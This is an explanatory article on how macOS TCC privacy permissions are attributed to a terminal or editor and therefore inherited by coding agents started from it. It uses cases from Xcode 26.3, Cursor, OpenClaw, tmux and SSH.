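# macOS privacy permissions (TCC) and the coding agents that inherit them from a terminal app

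## What TCC protects and how a coding agent meets it

Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC) is the part of macOS that records and enforces users' decisions about which apps can access private files, the camera, the microphone and other apps. Mac users know it mostly from its prompts for permission to open a folder or use the camera. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and edit files and run shell commands to carry out software tasks. Many people start coding agents inside a terminal app, and TCC then usually applies the terminal's permissions to the agent.

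Suppose a developer once wrote a script to back up the whole home folder. macOS blocked the script from parts of that folder, so the developer gave Apple's Terminal app Full Disk Access, the broadest file permission in TCC. The developer stopped using the script long ago, but Terminal still has the permission. Even the stricter controls that Apple is testing in macOS 27.3 don't remove it. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's assurance that permissions users granted earlier stay in effect. Now the developer opens Terminal and starts a coding agent in a project folder. If the agent runs a search that reaches the folder where Mail keeps its messages, no prompt appears, because TCC attributes the request to Terminal, the "responsible process", which already has Full Disk Access.

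Such leftovers are probably common. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC*, an explainer from a blog on Mac internals, recommends first trying Full Disk Access when an app has trouble with protected folders, because it is usually the simplest fix, but warns that this can leave many apps with access they do not need.

### The processes behind an agent

The language model usually runs on its provider's servers. The agent process is an ordinary program on the Mac that sends text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. It can perform some actions itself, such as reading a file or replacing a few lines in it. For the rest, it starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines, and the shell starts the programs named in the command, such as git, a compiler or a Python script. Those programs can start others. Running a project's tests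 may start dozens of processes, and much of their code comes from packages written by strangers.

All of these processes run under the developer's user account. Traditional Unix security separates accounts from one another but does little within a single account. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that every app has the full privileges of the user who runs it, so without further protection a note-taking app could read the same emails as the mail program. The same is true of a test runner that an agent starts.

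### Three layers in front of a file

These processes can open a file only if three sets of rules all allow it.

Unix permissions are the oldest of macOS's file access controls. They are stored with each file and determine whether its owner, its group and everyone else may read or write it. Access control lists, which Apple added in 2005, refine them. Both work the same way for every program, and since the developer owns nearly everything in the home folder, they rarely stop an agent there. However, as The Eclectic Light Company points out, even Full Disk Access does not let a program open a file whose permissions exclude the user.

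Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, is the second layer. A Seatbelt profile is a list of kernel-enforced rules that limit what a process and its children may do, such as which folders they may write to or whether they may open network connections. Sandboxed apps get their limits from entitlements, which are declarations that the developer signs into the app and the user cannot change. A command-line program normally has no such limits unless something starts it under a profile, as some coding agents do for the shell commands they run. A profile can only remove access, so it cannot override a denial by Unix permissions or TCC.

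TCC is the third layer. It applies rules per app, so it can treat two programs under the same account differently. It also covers things other than files, such as the camera.

When Unix permissions block a command, the command line normally shows "Permission denied". Seatbelt and TCC both produce "Operation not permitted", so neither an agent nor its user can tell from the message which of them blocked the command.

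### How TCC reaches a decision

A background process called tccd manages TCC. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* describes how macOS 26.4 handles a file request. When a program lists a folder or opens a file for reading, macOS passes the request to sandboxd, a sandbox helper process, which queries TCC. TCC looks for a stored decision, checks the app's code signature and other properties, and returns an approval or a denial.

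*TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* (2024) explains that Apple applies one general sandbox policy to every process, including programs with no sandbox profile of their own. Some rules in that policy allow an operation only if the user has approved access to a specific kind of data. The policy sorts files into storage classes according to the kind of data they hold, with around 130 classes in macOS 15.1. Everything inside any user's Downloads folder belongs to one class, and Safari's data belongs to another. Tools like cat and grep, which are decades older than TCC, therefore trigger a check just by opening a file. For the camera, Apple's framework queries tccd directly, and the general policy catches programs that bypass the framework to access the device.

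TCC groups protected resources into services, each with its own permission decision. The camera is `kTCCServiceCamera`, the Downloads folder is `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyDownloadsFolder`, and Full Disk Access is `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAllFiles`. The Privacy & Security pane in System Settings shows a simplified view of these services, along with some settings that TCC doesn't manage. For example, a separate process, locationd, runs Location Services, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2023) notes that resetting TCC doesn't change the Location Services settings.

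A grant is a stored decision that lets one identified program use one service. TCC keeps its decisions in small databases, one for each user and one for the whole system, according to Huntress' *Full Transparency*, a two-part guide from a security company. The second part of Huntress' *Full Transparency* takes a single row apart. Applied to the developer's Terminal, the main fields would look like this:

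| Field | What it holds | Terminal's Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|
| service | The protected category | `kTCCServiceSystemPolicyAllFiles` |
| client | The program, by identifier or path | `com.apple.Terminal` |
| client_type | 0 for a bundle identifier, 1 for an absolute path | 0 |
| auth_value | 0 denied, 1 unknown, 2 allowed, 3 limited | 2 |
| csreq | A code-signing requirement | A requirement that Apple's Terminal meets |

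A bundle identifier is the name stored inside a packaged app. Another developer can give an app the same name, so TCC also stores a requirement for the code signature, which cryptographically ties a program to its maker. TCC records programs without a bundle by their path on disk, which Huntress says is common for debugging tools. The developer was thinking only of the backup script, but the row records a decision about Terminal and doesn't mention the script.

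Users change grants in System Settings. Apple's `tccutil` command can erase decisions but cannot add them. Tsai, who develops Mac apps, still hears from customers who have added an app for Full Disk Access but cannot find it in the list, and he reports that the reset commands often fail. A developer who checks the settings before starting an agent may therefore see an incomplete list.

The databases need protection too, since a program that could write to them could grant itself any permission. The per-user database was open to programs with Full Disk Access until macOS 27 moved it to a protected location. Reguła (2026) welcomed the move in *Crossing the Golden Gate* because attackers with Full Disk Access can no longer change the user's privacy settings. According to a reader's comment on Tsai's blog post *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, the system-wide database has not moved.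 Both databases remain writable if the user turns off System Integrity Protection, which locks parts of macOS even against the root administrator account.

### The protected folders

Apple added the file protections in steps. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, macOS 10.13 was the first version in which users had to add an app in the settings before it could access the full storage device. The Eclectic Light Company dates the current form of TCC to the next version, macOS 10.14 (2018). Since macOS 10.15 (2019), apps have needed the user's consent to read files in Desktop, Documents, Downloads, iCloud Drive and network volumes. The number of privacy categories in the settings also grew, from seven in macOS Sierra (2016) to 20 in Ventura (2022), according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Should you reset its database or delete it?* (2023).

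The Eclectic Light Company could find no complete official list of protected folders and compiled one for macOS 26.4 (Apple's version numbers jumped from 15 to 26 in 2025):

- the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders in the user's home folder
- iCloud Drive
- third-party cloud storage
- removable volumes
- network volumes
- Time Machine backups

An app can ask for access to each of these places separately, and System Settings shows most of these grants under Files & Folders. Other protected data, including mail and messages, has no folder prompt and requires Full Disk Access. A project in a folder such as `~/code` is in neither group, so an agent can normally work on it without needing a TCC permission.

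macOS 27 extended the protection to some apps' own data. Reguła noticed this in a Terminal without Full Disk Access: a command to list Firefox's profile folder failed with "Operation not permitted", while the folder of MacPass, a password manager, opened as before. The difference came from a list of selected apps that Apple had built into sandboxd. The same release changed what happens when a program reaches for the container of another developer's app, the private folder in which a sandboxed app keeps its data. Earlier versions showed a prompt. macOS 27 refuses by default and shows nothing, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, and the user has to find the entry in Privacy & Security to allow it.

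Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* explains that in macOS 27.3, still in beta in early December 2026, a user who adds an app to the Full Disk Access list may get the option to choose specific protected folders instead. Pandey (2026) reports in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* that the latest beta also lets apps request particular sensitive folders themselves. Neither change narrows the access that the developer's Terminal already has.

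Sources disagree about whether writing to the listed folders requires permission. *Permissions, privacy and TCC* describes a prompt when a process without access tries to save into one. The same blog's article on macOS 26.4 describes the folder controls as applying only to reading, and includes a small test app whose Save buttons write files into protected folders with no TCC check. WWDC Notes' *Advances in macOS Security*, a summary of Apple's 2019 developer session on the macOS 10.15 protections, likewise describes consent as required for reading existing files but not for creating new ones. The test and the session notes are the better evidence, so an agent in a terminal with no grants can probably create a new file in Documents, even though it cannot list the folder's contents.

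### Consent and intent

macOS recognises two ways in which a user can approve access, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) calls them fundamentally different. Consent is an answer to a question about an app: the user clicks Allow in a prompt, or turns on a switch in System Settings. TCC stores the answer and reuses it. Intent is an action on a particular file, such as picking it in an Open dialog, double-clicking it in the Finder or dragging it onto an app. A further question at that point would be absurd, as The Eclectic Light Company's *A Guide to Catalina’s Privacy Protection* (2020) puts it, since the user has just chosen the file.

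To treat a choice as the user's intent, macOS must verify that a person made it. The Open dialog therefore runs outside the app, in a separate process that TCC approves automatically. The user sees the list of files in the folder, but the app receives only the file the user picks.

Command-line tools rarely have anything like this, because they have no windows and receive file names as text. When the developer types `cat ~/Documents/notes.txt`, the developer clearly means to open that file, but macOS receives only a request from `cat` with a path in it, and a script could produce the same request. With a coding agent, the model writes the path instead of the developer, who may have asked for a bug fix and have no idea which files the agent will open.

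The agent therefore needs the user's consent, which a command-line tool also gets through the terminal app. If Terminal doesn't have access to the Documents folder, macOS shows a prompt that names Terminal the first time a tool tries to read the folder. Once the user clicks Allow, any tool running in Terminal can read the folder without another prompt.

Dragging a file from the Finder into the terminal window is an exception, because macOS takes the drag to mean that the user wants Terminal to have access to the file. macOS marks the file with a hidden attribute, `com.apple.macl`, that grants this access. The mark remains after a restart and even after a reset of Terminal's privacy permissions, and the user cannot delete it without turning off System Integrity Protection.

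## How macOS decides whose permission counts

When `cat` opens a file in Documents, the prompt names Terminal because TCC checks the permissions of the responsible process, which is either the requesting program itself or another process that the program is attributed to. For almost everything people run in a terminal window, the responsible process is the terminal app. The attribution chain is the path TCC follows from the requesting program to the responsible process.

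### Requester, parent and account

The responsible process is easy to confuse with other information macOS has about a command. The table below uses the example of a `cat` command that a coding agent runs through a shell.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting process | The process that opens the file | `cat` |
| Parent process | The process that started the requesting process | The shell that the agent started |
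| Responsible process | The process whose grants TCC checks | Terminal |
| User account | The account whose Unix permissions apply | The developer's account |

macOS keeps these apart internally. Apple's *es_process_t* documents the record that security software receives about a process through Endpoint Security, Apple's monitoring interface. The record has separate fields for the parent, the original parent and the responsible process, and the user ID comes from yet another field. The parent needs two fields because a process can outlive the one that started it. In that case launchd, which starts and manages background services, becomes its new parent.

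If an agent uses `sudo` to run a command as root, the command gets past Unix permissions but still needs a TCC grant to open protected files. In *The Rules for Full Disk Access* (2018), a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer describes a helper tool that ran as root and still could not open the protected folders.

### One file read, step by step

Take a Mac on which Terminal has no grants.

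1. The developer opens Terminal from the Dock. Terminal is its own responsible process. TCC stores nothing yet, because starting a program is not a request for a protected resource.
2. Terminal starts a shell, and macOS charges the shell to Terminal. TCC still stores nothing. If the developer presses Tab to complete a file name inside Documents, the shell has to list the folder, and the prompt names Terminal.
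3. The developer types the agent's command, and the shell starts the agent. The agent may have its own name and code signature, but macOS charges it to Terminal too. If the agent opens a file in Documents with its own file-reading code, the prompt again names Terminal.
4. The agent starts a second shell to run a command. TCC has nothing to store for this step either, and any prompt that this shell triggers would name Terminal.
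5. The second shell starts `cat ~/Documents/notes.txt`. When `cat` opens the file, TCC follows the chain to Terminal and finds no decision about Terminal and the Documents folder, so macOS shows a prompt with Terminal's name. If the developer clicks Allow, TCC stores a row with `com.apple.Terminal` as the client. The row mentions neither `cat` nor the agent.

A refusal also applies to the terminal app as a whole. If the developer clicks Don't Allow because the prompt for the Documents folder appeared unexpectedly while the agent was working, the developer's own `ls ~/Documents` will then fail in that app.

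These steps apply a rule from another forum thread, *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, where Quinn, an engineer in Apple's developer support team, explains that macOS generally finds the responsible code by following the chain from child process to parent process. Quinn tried this on macOS 15.7.1 with Input Monitoring, the permission to read keystrokes meant for other apps. The test app already had the permission, and when Quinn changed its settings so that a child process did the monitoring, macOS traced the child to the app and allowed the monitoring without a prompt. The agent's chain is longer, but each link still connects a child process to its parent.

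### Listing the Calendars folder in Terminal

In 2018, when macOS 10.14 was new, Howard Oakley recorded how TCC attributed a request. For his Eclectic Light Company blog post *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain*, he typed `ls ~/Library/Calendars` in Terminal, which did not have Full Disk Access, and then read TCC's entries in the system log.

The first entries list `com.apple.ls` as the program seeking access, Terminal as the responsible app and Full Disk Access as the service. No app can get Full Disk Access through a prompt, and calendar data has its own narrower service, so TCC changed the request to one for Calendar access by Terminal, on behalf of `ls`.

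TCC then examined Terminal. A rule in TCC's database allowed Terminal to show prompts without the explanatory text that other apps need. TCC also checked which version of Apple's software development kit (SDK) Terminal was built with. When the prompt appeared, Oakley refused, and `ls` returned an error.

Next he quit Terminal, added it to the Full Disk Access list, reopened it and repeated the command. The log was much shorter this time. TCC built the same chain from `ls` to Terminal, found that Terminal had permission and approved the request.

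In this test, bash ran `ls` inside Terminal, and TCC checked Terminal's permissions, not bash's. Oakley had seen the same thing a little earlier with his own tool, `cmpxat`, which compares the extended attributes of two files. The prompt named Terminal, and once the user had agreed, other tools in Terminal could read the same class of data without a new prompt (*Mojave's privacy protection, command tools, and scripts*, The Eclectic Light Company, 2018). Both tests are old, but The Eclectic Light Company describes the same rule for macOS 26.4.

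### The same app, opened from the Finder and from iTerm

An experiment by Tor Arne Vestbø, a developer at the software company Qt, shows that TCC would name Terminal even if `ls` were an app with its own identity rather than a bare command.

In Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, Vestbø describes writing a small program that tries to open the Calendars folder and prints whether it succeeded, then packaging it as an app with the bundle identifier `com.company.MyApp`. When Vestbø opened the app from the Finder, the permission prompt showed the app's name, and the answer was listed under that name in the privacy settings. Vestbø then erased the decision with `tccutil` and started the same app from a shell in iTerm, an alternative to Apple's Terminal, by typing the path of its executable. The prompt now showed iTerm's name instead of the app's.

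To read out the responsible process, Vestbø used `launchctl`, the command-line tool for launchd:

`sudo launchctl procinfo $(pidof MyApp) | grep responsible`

The part in parentheses supplies the running app's process ID, `procinfo` prints what macOS knows about that process, and `grep` keeps only the lines about responsibility. The two launches gave different results:

| How Vestbø started the app | Responsible process ID | Responsible program |
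|---|---|---|
| From the shell in iTerm | 1471 | iTerm2 |
| From the Finder, or with the `open` command | 3425 | MyApp |

Launching an app with `open` has the same effect here as launching it from the Finder, because `open` passes the launch to macOS and the app does not become a child of the shell. The code and the bundle identifier were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the app was launched. A coding agent therefore doesn't get its own TCC entry merely by having a signed executable. A developer can run Vestbø's command with an agent's process ID to see which app's permissions the agent is using.

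Vestbø also tried two other development tools, CLion and Visual Studio Code, and found that macOS treated each one as responsible for the programs it launched. An agent running in an editor's built-in terminal therefore probably uses the editor's permissions.

TCC checks the terminal's grants when a child process requests access, rather than giving the child a grant of its own. The child in effect inherits the terminal's permissions, as Vestbø describes, and a change to the terminal's settings also changes what the agent can do, though not always at once. According to The Eclectic Light Company, changes under Files & Folders apply immediately, while changes to Full Disk Access apply only after the user quits and reopens the app. If a developer switches off Terminal's Full Disk Access during an agent's session, the agent keeps that access until the developer quits Terminal.

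### The explanation in the prompt

A privacy prompt can include a sentence from the app's developer explaining the request. Apple calls this a usage description, or purpose string, and the developer puts it in `Info.plist`, a property file inside the app. Martel, Yancey and Jacobson (2018) told Mac developers in the session *Your Apps and the Future of macOS Security* that the string exists to help the user decide and to show macOS that the developer meant the app to use that kind of data.

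Apps built with the macOS 10.14 SDK or later must include the description to access contacts, calendars, photos, the camera and the microphone. Sources differ on what happens without it. Martel and colleagues told developers that macOS would treat the access as unintended and the app would exit, whereas Oakley says macOS refuses access automatically, without a prompt. Quinn describes the same silent failure for Apple events, the commands one app uses to control another. The description is optional for the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, though Apple's engineers strongly recommended it in the 2019 developer session *Advances in macOS Security*.

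When a program runs inside another app, the responsible app has to supply the usage description. Vestbø came across the subject because Qt Creator, the company's code editor, was accumulating usage descriptions for contacts, calendars and photos, which Vestbø didn't expect a code editor to need. Users were running their own apps from Qt Creator, and if one of those apps needed a usage description, the only fix was to add it to Qt Creator.

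Makers of terminal apps face the same choice. If a terminal has no calendar description, an agent's attempt to read the calendar fails without prompting the user. If it has one, the prompt shows the same description whether the request comes from an agent, a backup script or malware. The terminal's developer can't know which program will trigger the prompt, so the developer can say little more than that a program in the terminal is requesting access. In Oakley's test, Apple's Terminal didn't need a description, and the user saw Terminal's name and the kind of data, with no reason for the request.

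### A rule designed for helper tools

Apple's *TN3179*, a technical note on the permission to contact devices on the local network, explains the reason for the rule. If an app starts a helper tool that uses the network, macOS treats the app as the responsible code. This lets macOS show a name the user recognises, along with the app's usage description, and record one choice for the whole app.

This works well for a mail app with a separate indexing tool. The user chose the app, the app's maker supplied the tool, and most people would not understand a prompt that named the tool.

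A terminal's maker, by contrast, supplies few of the programs that run in it and doesn't know what most of them do. Vestbø, too, finds the rule sensible for helpers but surprising for terminals. Oakley points out that giving Terminal Full Disk Access also gives it to every command-line tool run in Terminal's shell, including any flawed or malicious ones. Attackers exploit this in ClickFix attacks by tricking people into pasting harmful commands into Terminal.

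Other apps can also benefit from the terminal's permissions. Tsai's *Terminal and Full Disk Access* (2022) quotes the Mac developer Jeff Johnson as saying that any unsandboxed app can open an executable shell script in Terminal. The script then runs with Terminal's permissions, even if the app that opened it has none, because macOS attributes a program's actions to the app in which it runs, regardless of who wanted it to run.

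But attributing each request to the program that makes it would also cause problems. If `cat` had permission to read the Documents folder, any script could use `cat` to read the files there. Quinn, whom Tsai also quotes, describes a similar problem with interpreters, the programs that run scripts. macOS cannot distinguish an interpreter's own file operations from those of the script it is running, so permission given to Python would cover every Python script on the Mac. Quinn's solution is to package the script as a standalone program that macOS can track, which is easy for AppleScript but not for shell scripts. The user would also have to launch the packaged script as an app, because macOS still treated Vestbø's packaged app as iTerm when it was launched from the shell.

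### Why TCC cannot separate the agent from the user

Suppose the developer types `cat ~/Documents/notes.txt` in one Terminal tab while an agent runs the same command in another. In both tabs, the requesting program is `cat`, the responsible process is Terminal, and the account is the developer's. The only relevant difference is that one `cat` descends from the agent. macOS has information about parent processes, as the Endpoint Security record shows, but a TCC grant has no field for them, so the developer cannot set a rule that lets Terminal read Documents except when an agent started the command.

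Because one answer covers every tool run in Terminal, a developer who clicked Allow for an `ls` command in January has also given the same access to an agent installed in June. If the agent triggers the prompt, clicking Allow also gives access to every tool that later runs in Terminal, including the installation scripts of downloaded packages. Martel and colleagues presented the limit of one prompt per app for each kind of data as a benefit to users. In a terminal, the first program to request the data triggers that prompt. In 2018 Oakley suggested that people who only occasionally run command-line tools should switch Terminal off in the privacy lists, so that other tools would not get the same access without a new prompt.

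Even the first prompt identifies only Terminal as the requester, so a developer with two agents and a test run in progress has to guess which of them caused it. For protected files, macOS also blocks the requesting thread until the user answers, so an unattended agent can get stuck on a single file.

It is also hard to tell afterwards which program used Terminal's permissions. In macOS 15.4, Apple began to notify security software when a TCC permission changes. Objective-See, which makes security tools for the Mac, tested this in a beta with a component of the JokerSpy malware that checks which permissions it has. When started from Terminal, the component reported that it had Full Disk Access. Its check of another permission, Accessibility, produced a TCC notification, but this identified only `com.apple.Terminal`, not the malware, and the optional field for the responsible process was empty.

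The system log is more informative, since Oakley's trace included both `ls` and Terminal. However, the shell between them does not appear in the entries he published, and an agent would run in a similar position. Monitoring that relies on the log could also break. Objective-See quotes a warning from the makers of Kronos, a tool that reads TCC's log messages, that Apple could change or remove them.

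### How far Apple documents the rule

Apple has not published a full account of attribution. Tsai thinks Quinn's forum posts are probably the most authoritative information on Full Disk Access. But in *When is the kTCCServiceEndpointSecurityClient permission set by macOS?*, Quinn calls the TCC database an implementation detail and declines to explain it.

Quinn also warns that a child process may do something that breaks the chain from child to parent, and that macOS does not always follow the chain as one might expect. One deliberate way to break it is disclaiming, a launch option that makes a child its own responsible process. The developer who had asked for Quinn's help had a different problem. A Python program that the developer's app started could not use the Screen Recording, Input Monitoring and Accessibility permissions that users had granted the app. Quinn's own test with a child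 process worked, so the general rule of following the chain did not explain the failure.

Developers have often had to work out the rules by experiment. One contributor to the 2018 forum thread found that a command-line helper on the Full Disk Access list had access in the third beta of macOS 10.14 but not in the fourth.

Local network access has its own exceptions. Apple's technical note lists command-line tools run from Terminal as automatically allowed. In *Unclear working of Local Network Privacy feature on macOS Sequoia*, Quinn explains that this is because Terminal is the responsible code and, as a system app, is not subject to this permission. By that reasoning, tools run from a third-party terminal would not be exempt.

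Users' reports only partly fit this explanation. The developer Quinn was replying to started a packaged app from Terminal and got a prompt for Terminal. In *Local Network Privacy not Working as Documented* (2025), another developer reports prompts both in a terminal app and in Visual Studio Code's terminal, and says some tests still failed after permission was given. The Visual Studio Code prompts fit Quinn's explanation, but if the other terminal was Apple's, the prompts there contradict it. The technical note also describes a bug that suppresses the local network prompt when the requesting process exits very quickly, as many shell commands do.

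Other services have similar problems. Commenting on Vestbø's experiment in a post also titled *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, Tsai reports that when he runs an app from Xcode, Apple's development environment, the prompts for Contacts or Automation often don't appear and the requests fail. A failed request from an agent is therefore weak evidence that the user refused permission.

A program that works when run from a terminal may still fail when it is started another way. *macOS 15 (Sequoia): Endpoint Security client runs by hand, but LaunchDaemon fails* describes a security program that worked when its developers started it from a terminal. When launchd started it as a background service, it failed with an error about missing Full Disk Access. For background jobs that weren't started by an app, Oakley recommends trying Full Disk Access for the tool first, then for the script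 that calls it, the shell that runs the script, and finally any app that contains them. Some jobs work only if bash itself has Full Disk Access.

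## Agents that answer for themselves instead of for the terminal

An agent stops using the terminal's permissions when TCC no longer attributes its requests to the terminal. This can happen when the program that starts the agent disclaims responsibility for it, when launchd runs the agent as a background service, or when the user starts it in a remote session. In two of the cases below, nobody has shown which program TCC holds responsible.

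| How the agent runs | Program TCC charges | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its launcher disclaims it | The agent | Tests with a debugger and a small launch tool |
| Inside Xcode 26.3 | The agent's executable, identified by path | Rows from one user's TCC database |
| Inside Cursor, using Xcode's tools | Unsettled | Conflicting reports from users and staff |
| As a background service | Usually the program launchd started, such as `node` or `sh` | Vendor documentation and user reports |
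| Over SSH | `sshd-keygen-wrapper` | A log trace from 2018 and a settings list from 2026 |
| In tmux | Unsettled | One user's report |

### How disclaiming works

A Mac program can start another with `posix_spawn`, which takes the new program's path and a set of launch attributes. If the parent first calls `responsibility_spawnattrs_setdisclaim` on those attributes, the child becomes its own responsible process. Disclaiming changes only which process is responsible, so the new program can still be a child of the one that launched it. The child should then also be the responsible process for programs it starts in the ordinary way.

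Vestbø discovered this through LLDB, an open-source debugger. The test app was its own responsible process when it was started from LLDB instead of directly from a shell. Vestbø traced the difference to a change from August 2020. In *Upstream macOS TCC code*, JDevlieghere (2020) explains that the change was meant to make the program being debugged, instead of the debugger, responsible for the privileges it needs. A developer testing a calendar app can then see the app's own prompt and doesn't have to give the debugger access to the calendar.

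LLVM's *PosixSpawnResponsible.h*, the source file that sets the attribute, declares the function itself and looks it up by name at run time, which suggests that Apple does not offer it as a public interface. If the lookup fails, the code returns success and the launch goes ahead without an error. TCC would then presumably treat the launcher as responsible for the program, as usual.

Vestbø built a small `disclaim` command on the same function, and Qt Creator 7 adopted the method for the apps it runs, which let Qt remove the extra usage descriptions from Qt Creator. But Qt says those apps no longer inherit Qt Creator's entitlements under the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions that developers can turn on when they sign an app. Some apps therefore have to declare their own entitlements, and a disclaimed agent might have to as well.

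A terminal app can also disclaim its child processes. Nachman's *Add an experimental flag to disclaim ownership of children of iTermServer* describes an iTerm2 setting that does this. Without it, a program that uses Bluetooth, for example, crashes if iTerm2 lacks the matching usage description, and Apple keeps adding new kinds of usage description. Nachman left the setting off by default to avoid adding risk to the upcoming 3.5 release.

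Nachman's test produced a Bluetooth prompt with empty quotation marks where the app's name should have been. Nachman also writes in the commit message that, confusingly, disclaiming a child causes macOS to hold iTerm2 responsible for it. That is the opposite of Vestbø's result, and the message includes no process information that would show which is correct.

Even if the setting works as its name suggests, it may not give an agent a separate identity. If the terminal disclaims only the shell, the agent's chain should end at the shell, as should the chains of everything else the developer runs there. To separate the agent, the program that launches it has to disclaim it.

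### The Claude agent in Xcode 26.3

Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026) announced that developers could use Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex directly in Xcode. Adding an agent takes one click in Xcode's settings, and MacRumors' *Xcode 26.3 Lets AI Agents From Anthropic and OpenAI Build Apps Autonomously* (2026) reports that the agents can update automatically.

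In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, the developer drewolbrich describes clicking the wrong button in a prompt a few days after the announcement and accidentally denying the agent access to the Desktop folder. The prompt was unexpected because Xcode's older, non-agent Claude assistant could freely read Desktop files attached to a chat. After the refusal, Claude Agent could not read such attachments. The Files & Folders list in System Settings had no entry for the agent, so there was no switch to turn its access back on.

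drewolbrich then looked in the per-user TCC database and found two recent rows, one for the Desktop folder and one for Downloads. Both had the same client, a file inside drewolbrich's home folder:

`~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude`

TCC had therefore attributed the requests to the agent's executable instead of to Xcode. It is unclear from the rows how Xcode caused this. It may disclaim the agent or have launchd start it. Years earlier, Vestbø had noticed that apps run from Xcode without the debugger were direct children of launchd, but could not determine how Xcode did that either.

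`tccutil` can reset the decisions for a single app only if it gets a bundle identifier. The agent had only a path, so the command failed with an error saying that no such bundle identifier existed. `tccutil` can also reset a whole service at once, but drewolbrich doesn't mention trying this, and it would have erased the decisions about other apps' access to the Desktop folder too. Instead, drewolbrich deleted the agent's rows from the database with `sqlite3`, a general database tool, stopped tccd and restarted Xcode. This worked, but editing the database normally requires Full Disk Access, so the terminal needed access to nearly everything to undo one folder decision. The same edit should fail on macOS 27, where the database has moved.

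Apple knew about part of the problem. According to iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support* (2026), it was a known issue that if a user denies Claude or Codex access to a project in Desktop, Documents or Downloads, the agent stays locked out until the user changes the permission in System Settings or moves the project. The issue remained in the final version, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support* (2026). drewolbrich had read the release notes beforehand but did not make the connection when the prompt appeared, and the System Settings remedy was not available in that case.

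The missing entry resembles a bug in how System Settings lists programs without a bundle. In *Issue*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes building the same screen-capture program for macOS 26.1 as a plain executable and as an app. Both prompted for permission and worked once they had it, but only the app appeared under Screen & System Audio Recording. Dragging the plain executable into the list made no difference. Quinn called this a bug and had seen reports of it for Full Disk Access too. Another developer wrote that a similar fault with Accessibility was gone in the 26.3 beta. None of them tested Files & Folders, so the link to the Xcode case is likely but unproven.

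### Cursor and the prompts about Xcode

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, based on Visual Studio Code. It can connect to Xcode through `mcpbridge`, a small program that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools. In the Cursor forum thread *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode" when using xcode-tools*, a user reports that after they clicked Allow, the prompt came back after restarts and sometimes several times in one session.

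The user blamed Cursor Helper (Plugin), the process that starts `mcpbridge`. Its bundle identifier is `com.github.Electron.helper`, the default for every app built on the Electron framework, so macOS might not be able to distinguish it from other apps' helpers. Unlike the main Cursor app, it also lacks the entitlement for sending Apple events. Cursor's staff confirmed the missing entitlement and at first accepted the whole explanation.

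Cursor staff tested this on macOS 26.4 by having tools started by Cursor send Apple events to Safari, Calendar and Keynote. Prompts appeared, but the permission survived a restart. A user on a company-managed Mac with macOS 26.4.1 still had to click Allow several times when running multiple agents, even though the Automation list already showed Cursor with Xcode switched on. Staff concluded, without providing a log as evidence, that macOS records the approval at one level while each helper process triggers its own prompt.

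TCC may not produce these prompts at all. iClarified notes that Xcode 26.3 has its own permissions system for outside tools. The prompt refers to "access" to Xcode, whereas macOS's Automation prompts refer to controlling an app. The name in the prompt, "cursor-vscode", also matches neither the Cursor app nor the helper's bundle identifier. A permission kept by Xcode would also explain why the staff's tests with other apps went well. A TCC log captured during one of the prompts could settle the question, but nobody in the thread posted one.

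The first thread closed automatically without a fix. A user running a May 2026 version of Cursor opened a second thread with the same title and reported a prompt every time the agent called Xcode's tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, needed only one click for the same task. The difference suggests the cause is how Cursor identifies itself or starts its helpers, regardless of which part of the system shows the prompt.

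### Agents that run as background services

An agent that works while its user is away often runs as a service that launchd starts, with no terminal above it in the chain. *macOS permissions*, a page in the documentation for one such agent, OpenClaw, warns that a command can work in Terminal but fail from the Gateway, OpenClaw's background service. In its example, a program tries to reach a device on the local network. macOS may refuse the connection without prompting the user, and the program receives the error "No route to host", which looks like a network fault. The user has to find the right entry under Local Network in System Settings, where it is often called `node`.

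OpenClaw runs on Node, a program that many other tools also use to run JavaScript. OpenClaw warns against giving a shared `node` executable the Accessibility permission, which lets a program operate other apps' windows, because any JavaScript package that runs through the same executable may inherit it. An agent that uses Node's identity instead of the terminal's therefore still shares an identity with other software. Node's identity may even be harder to judge, since people know when they open a terminal but not always when a program uses Node.

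Shell scripts cause the same problem. In *daemons are unable to access files or folders*, another thread on Apple's forum, a user describes a service that launchd started through a `/bin/sh` script. Adding the service itself to Full Disk Access didn't help, but adding `/bin/sh` did. TCC apparently attributed the request to the shell, the first program launchd had started. Other services that launchd starts through `/bin/sh` would then presumably get the same access. Another user in the thread recommends moving the files out of the protected folders, and OpenClaw similarly suggests keeping files in its own workspace folder.

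### Remote sessions and tmux

SSH lets a user open a shell on a Mac from another computer. Because the terminal window is on the other computer, the Mac's TCC has to attribute the session to something local. Oakley (2018), in *Who put that in my Full Disk Access list?*, traced an `ls` command run on the Calendars folder over SSH. The log listed `sshd`, the SSH server, as the responsible process, but gave its path as that of `sshd-keygen-wrapper`, a small helper that Apple supplies. The helper's entry in the Full Disk Access list determined whether access was allowed.

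In macOS 10.14, the first time a remote user asked for protected data, TCC added the helper to the list with access switched on, without asking for approval. Switching the entry off blocked access, but removing it restored the default, so the next remote request succeeded again. With the entry off, TCC then checked the narrower Calendar permission, which required a prompt, and refused access because it could not show one.

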